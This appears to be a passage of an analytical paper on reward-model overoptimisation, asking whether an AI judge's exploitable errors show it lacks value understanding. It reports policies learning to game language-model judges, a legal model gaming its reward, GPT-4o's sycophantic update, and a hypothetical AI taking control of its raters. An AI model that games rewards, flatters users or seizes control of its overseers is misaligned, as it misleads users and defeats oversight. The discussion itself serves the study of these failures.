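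The same problem arises with old human ratings. If an annotator chose the padded answer three years ago and has since left the company, nobody can warn them and ask again. The click alone doesn't show whether they understood what the user needed, so we would rely on what we know about people in general. A reward model's score is just as inconclusive, and we have much less general knowledge to rely on. Parity therefore requires leaving the question open for the reward model, rather than assuming that it would have passed such a test.

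Lukassen's typed decision models, which accept written instructions but return only probabilities, fall between the two kinds of AI judge. Seven of the eight models were still sensitive to the order of the answers in one alternative task format, and all eight were in another. The 2026 language models may have been less affected because they can write out their reasoning, but they may also just be more capable.

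Researchers can still run part of the correction test on a reward model by changing the user's question. If the user adds "I only need the number of days", the padded egg answer's score should fall relative to the short one's. If the user asks for the science behind it, a longer, accurate answer should score higher than before. A model that responds this way is adjusting how it scores length to what the user wants. Xu and colleagues' results on maths suggest that some reward models might do badly on this test, since deleting the question changed the models' scores less than deleting steps of the solution did.

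Value understanding, as defined here, includes being able to explain why one answer serves someone better. A human annotator can give that explanation, even though their click doesn't contain one, but a reward model that can return only a number can't. This difference bears directly on understanding, but it is unrelated to bias, because a reward model unaffected by length, confidence or flattery would be equally unable to explain itself. The difference therefore doesn't support inferring from an AI judge's biases that it lacks understanding.

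## Does the parity hold when a system is trained against the judge?

A human rater usually compares a few answers at a time, while an AI judge that supplies a training signal scores thousands from a policy that is learning what earns a high score. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small policies that wrote 64 answers per step for at least 150 steps, so each judge scored at least 9,600 answers. A person would need 480 hours to score 9,600 answers at three minutes each.

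Training against the judge is the strongest reason for treating people and AI judges unequally. Training searches so many outputs that it can find mistakes a rater would almost never encounter, and it then makes those mistakes common. Developers are right to worry about this, but it is evidence against an AI judge's understanding of values only if a judge that understood them would have withstood the same search.

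### Picking the highest score

Suppose an answer's score is its quality plus an error. Quality and error are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1).

If someone keeps the higher-scoring of two answers, its expected score is 0.80 but its expected quality is only 0.40. For the best of 100 answers, the figures are 3.55 and 1.77. The winner wins partly because it is good and partly because the judge happened to overrate it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule, which for averages of zero is:

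expected quality = score × Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(error)]

Quality and error both have a variance of 1 here, so half of the winning score is quality. If the error variance were 3, only a quarter of it would be.

In this example, the judge overrates the winner by more and more as selection increases, but the winner also keeps getting better. That can change when the error has heavier tails, meaning extreme errors are more common than under the bell curve. As a crude illustration, suppose one answer in 1,000 contains something that earns it an enormous bonus from the judge, whatever its quality. The bonuses vary so much that the answer with the largest one always wins.

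| Answers to choose from | Winner's score, normal error | Winner's quality, normal error | Winner's quality, with rare bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

Among 100 answers, there is a 90% chance that none has a bonus. Among 10,000, at least one almost certainly does, and the winner is then no better on average than an answer picked at random.

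Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general version of this. If the error is independent of quality and has much heavier tails, selecting for ever higher scores eventually brings quality back to the average. If the error is independent but its tails are light enough, and quality has no upper limit, quality keeps rising. The two reward models they examined seemed to have light-tailed error, although one test was ambiguous. Kwa and colleagues also think that error and quality are probably not independent in practice, so the result is only partly reassuring.

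The same arithmetic applies to human and AI judges. A human rater who compares two answers is in the top row of the table, while an AI judge whose scores train a policy is much further down. If the human rater's scores trained the policy instead, selection would magnify the human's errors.

One practical advantage of human raters is that developers can average the scores of several people. If four raters' errors are independent, averaging reduces the error variance from 1 to 0.25, and quality accounts for 80% of the winning score. But averaging doesn't remove errors that the raters share, such as a weakness for flattery. Asking one AI judge four times probably helps less, since most of its errors are likely to recur.

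### Overoptimisation in experiments

Gao and his co-authors measured the effect in language models in 2022. Human ratings were too expensive, so they had a large reward model label 100,000 comparisons instead, and trained smaller reward models on these labels. They then optimised answers for a smaller model's score and used the large model to check whether the answers had improved. Both scores rose at first, but with more optimisation the smaller model's score kept rising while the large model's fell, a pattern called overoptimisation.

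When they picked the best of n answers, the real gain R followed a simple curve:

R = d(α − βd), where d² = log n − (n − 1)/n

The distance d measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the policy would ordinarily write. It is 0.44 for the best of 2 answers and 1.90 for the best of 100. α describes how much selection helps at first, and β describes how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that gain. Quality peaks at d = α/2β, and beyond d = α/β the chosen answers are worse than unselected ones. The researchers worked out the curve's form from searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it held when they extended the search to 60,000.

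The table shows that independent normal errors can't produce this fall. Gao and colleagues suspect that the main cause is answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the model may keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping.

The experiment leaves out human error, because Gao and colleagues treated the large model's verdict as the truth. They acknowledge that raters can also choose something that only appears to be what they want, and mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball.

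Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. Again a large reward model stood in for people, and the researchers trained smaller ones on up to 300,000 comparisons. The greatest real gain grew roughly in line with:

√min(log M, K)

M is the number of comparisons, and K is d², where d is the distance in Gao's curve. More optimisation therefore helps only until K reaches about log M, and more data raises that limit slowly. Ignoring constants, increasing the number of comparisons from 3,000 to 300,000 raises the largest possible gain by about a quarter. Aouad and colleagues conclude that optimising for a reward is much like choosing among independent normal draws with noisy feedback, a setup close to the worked example. They have not yet tested the law on human preferences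 or on a policy in training.

Wang's experiments did train policies. The judges were language models that gave a yes-or-no verdict on whether a solution to a maths problem was correct, without seeing the right answer. The table shows results for the smaller of the two policies on 200 problems it had not trained on.

| Judge | Answers the judge accepted, before and after | Answers that were right, before and after |
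|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1 billion parameters | 62%, 100% | 33%, 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 57%, 91% | 33%, 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 47%, 58% | 33%, 33% |

The smaller policy made no detectable gain even when the reward came from the answer key, so the judges were not the only reason for the lack of progress. The larger policy improved by about 5 percentage points with the answer key but made no clear gain with any judge.

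The 7-billion-parameter judge accepted one answer in which every step was right except the last, which gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31. For the smaller policy, the share of wrong answers that this judge accepted rose from 16% to about 47% in the later part of training. Wang trained only the policies, so the judge didn't change, and the rise can't mean that it lost any understanding of arithmetic. It could still mean that the judge understood less than its early results suggested.

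Some evidence supports that reading. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training generally accepted fewer wrong answers after it. A judge's resistance to a policy is therefore related to its ability, although these were small models and even the better judges were far from safe. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), giving an evaluator more capacity to reason doesn't necessarily make it more robust to overoptimisation.

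Training can also exploit the features that sway human raters. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained to answer legal questions lost 43 percentage points of accuracy on 320 test questions while its training reward rose. Its answers grew by 86 words and gained citations and legal jargon.

### When people are the target

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later because it was sycophantic. The update also validated users' doubts and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

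OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before it released the update. Its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company went ahead because of the users' response. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

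This looks like overoptimisation with people as the judges, since users approved of a model that served them worse. The account can't show how much of the problem came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because OpenAI had changed several things at once and gave no figures. Even if the ratings caused all of it, that would be a poor reason to conclude that ChatGPT's users don't understand human values. People can enjoy a flattering answer and still object to an assistant that keeps flattering them, and users' feedback in the days after the release helped OpenAI see that the update had gone wrong.

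Researchers have also trained AI systems to steer people's choices in simple laboratory tasks. Dezfouli and colleagues (2020) first trained the systems against models of human choice and then tried them on people, much as a developer trains a policy against a reward model instead of the raters themselves. The raters in Wen's experiments also accepted more wrong answers after the model's training, though the set-up was flawed.

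Some meaningless inputs get high scores from AI judges, which is harder to excuse than a preference for padding. It isn't clear whether people have an equivalent weakness. The closest evidence is about images. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* reports that small changes designed to mislead image classifiers also influenced how people classified the images, but far less than they influenced the classifiers.

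Such comparisons are hard to make fair. According to *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, a network may choose among 1,000 labels while people in an experiment choose among only a few, which can affect how much the two seem to agree. Machine-learning models also generated the changes to the pictures, so the changes targeted machines' weaknesses. Nobody can show one person millions of slightly different answers and wipe their memory after each, so people may have blind spots that no one has been able to look for. Still, most raters would recognise gibberish. An AI judge that prefers it to a good answer isn't responding to what the words mean, at least in that case, so there is a real difference between people and some AI judges.

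### Do values have to withstand a search?

Yudkowsky argues that a model of human ratings has to learn the raters' systematic errors too. He concludes that an AI system that learned the ratings perfectly and then maximised them perfectly would kill the raters.

In the dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, one writer argues that a reward model would be fine if it were only slightly wrong everywhere, but that it is dangerous because in some situations people's ratings differ wildly from what they want. A mild example is a day at a theme park, where someone might spend 95% of the time in queues but remember them as only 30% of the day. A rating given that evening would largely overlook the queues.

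A powerful AI system that aimed at high ratings could do much worse, for instance by taking control of the raters or the software that records their votes. The first writer doubts this, because training would penalise such plans and might leave the system with a plain aversion to hurting people. The second replies that a system aware of how it was trained might avoid such plans only while someone could still penalise it for them. Both agree that the problem might largely disappear if raters knew everything.

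Commenters disagreed about the mathematics. One pointed out that selecting very hard for quality plus error can still produce excellent results if the distributions of quality and error have the right tails, as in Kwa's theorem. Another objected to treating the score as quality plus error, because the score may be almost unrelated to quality on unfamiliar answers.

Yudkowsky's argument begins with human mistakes, so it would apply both to a reward model that had learned its raters perfectly and to raters who gave every score themselves. If it is right, unlimited optimisation against human judges is no safer than against AI judges. It doesn't imply that either kind of judge fails to understand values.

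Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that values don't need to withstand a search of this kind, because people don't use their values that way. He imagines a mother who wants her son to work hard. In one version the boy comes to care about working hard, and in the other he cares only about doing what his mother would judge to be hard work. As the second boy gets cleverer, he looks for anything that raises her opinion of his plans. If she has a crush on the gym teacher that biases her judgement, he spends more time near the gym teacher. The boy who cares about hard work has no reason to look for such loopholes, because using them wouldn't be working hard.

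Turner thinks values guide the search for things to do, and can do this well without being perfect. Someone who knows they are easily swayed by praise can ask a blunt friend to read their novel. They still have the weakness, but they aren't trying to exploit it. An AI judge used in training is in the mother's position, because the policy is rewarded for whatever the judge scores highly. Turner doubts that anyone can build an evaluator that withstands a superintelligent search, even for a goal as simple as petting dogs. If so, failure under such a search is weak evidence about whether the evaluator understood the goal.

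Turner's argument is limited to an AI system that wants a high evaluation for its own sake. Training a policy on a judge's scores needn't produce such a system, but it can reinforce the judge's mistakes even if the policy doesn't want anything.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that the boy who cares about hard work must have got his values from somewhere. If his mother rewarded him at the wrong moments, he might come to value difficulty instead, and enrol in ever harder courses while his grades fell. Shah also argued that an evaluator doesn't have to be perfect, only good enough that the system it evaluates can't exploit its errors. Another commenter observed that the more plans people consider, the greater their risk of choosing one that only looks good, even if they sincerely want a good one. Turner accepts that someone with good values can be fooled, but maintains that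 they will try to avoid being fooled, whereas a system that wants high evaluations will seek it out.

Shah's reply is a good reason to care about a human or AI judge's errors during training, because the policy may learn from them. But it doesn't settle whether the judge understands what it is judging. The mother in the story can know what hard work is and still reward the wrong thing or fall for her son's tricks.

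### A safe target and a judge that understands

A judge can be safe to optimise against without understanding anything. In Wang's control runs, the reward came from a program that compared the policy's final number with the answer key. The program understands no mathematics, but it rejects 31 when the answer is 41, however fluent the argument for 31. A judge can also understand a great deal and still be unsafe to optimise against, as the mother is. So claim (1), that exploitable errors rule out an understanding of human values, still fails if it is narrowed to errors that lead to overoptimisation.

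A developer can therefore trust a human rater to compare two answers and, without contradiction, refuse to train a policy for long on an AI judge's scores, because the decision depends on how many answers the judge will score and how much damage its errors could do. By the same reasoning, the developer should be wary of training for long on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

A sceptic would be partly right to object that value understanding includes judging unfamiliar cases well, and that a policy in training is an excellent source of them. But the policy's search shows only that a mistake exists, not how common it is. The judge with rare bonuses goes badly wrong on one answer in 1,000. Someone who checked it on 100 ordinary answers would have a 90% chance of finding no mistakes, while a policy that could try 10,000 would almost certainly find one.

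The kind of error the search finds in a judge is more informative than the fact that it found one. A judge that accepts a wrong sum has made an error about facts, while a judge that comes to prefer answers that humiliate the user has made an error about values. In the second case, it matters whether the judge withdraws its verdict when someone points out the humiliation.

Comparing how well different judges resist the same search is also somewhat informative, as Wang's comparison of stronger and weaker judges suggests. To use such a comparison as evidence against AI judges in particular, researchers would have to train the same kind of policy against people and against AI judges, with the same number of scored answers, and compare how often the people and the AI judges ended up rewarding answers that serve the user badly. Comparing a judge that has evaluated 9,600 answers with a rater who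 has evaluated two mostly measures the difference in the number of answers.
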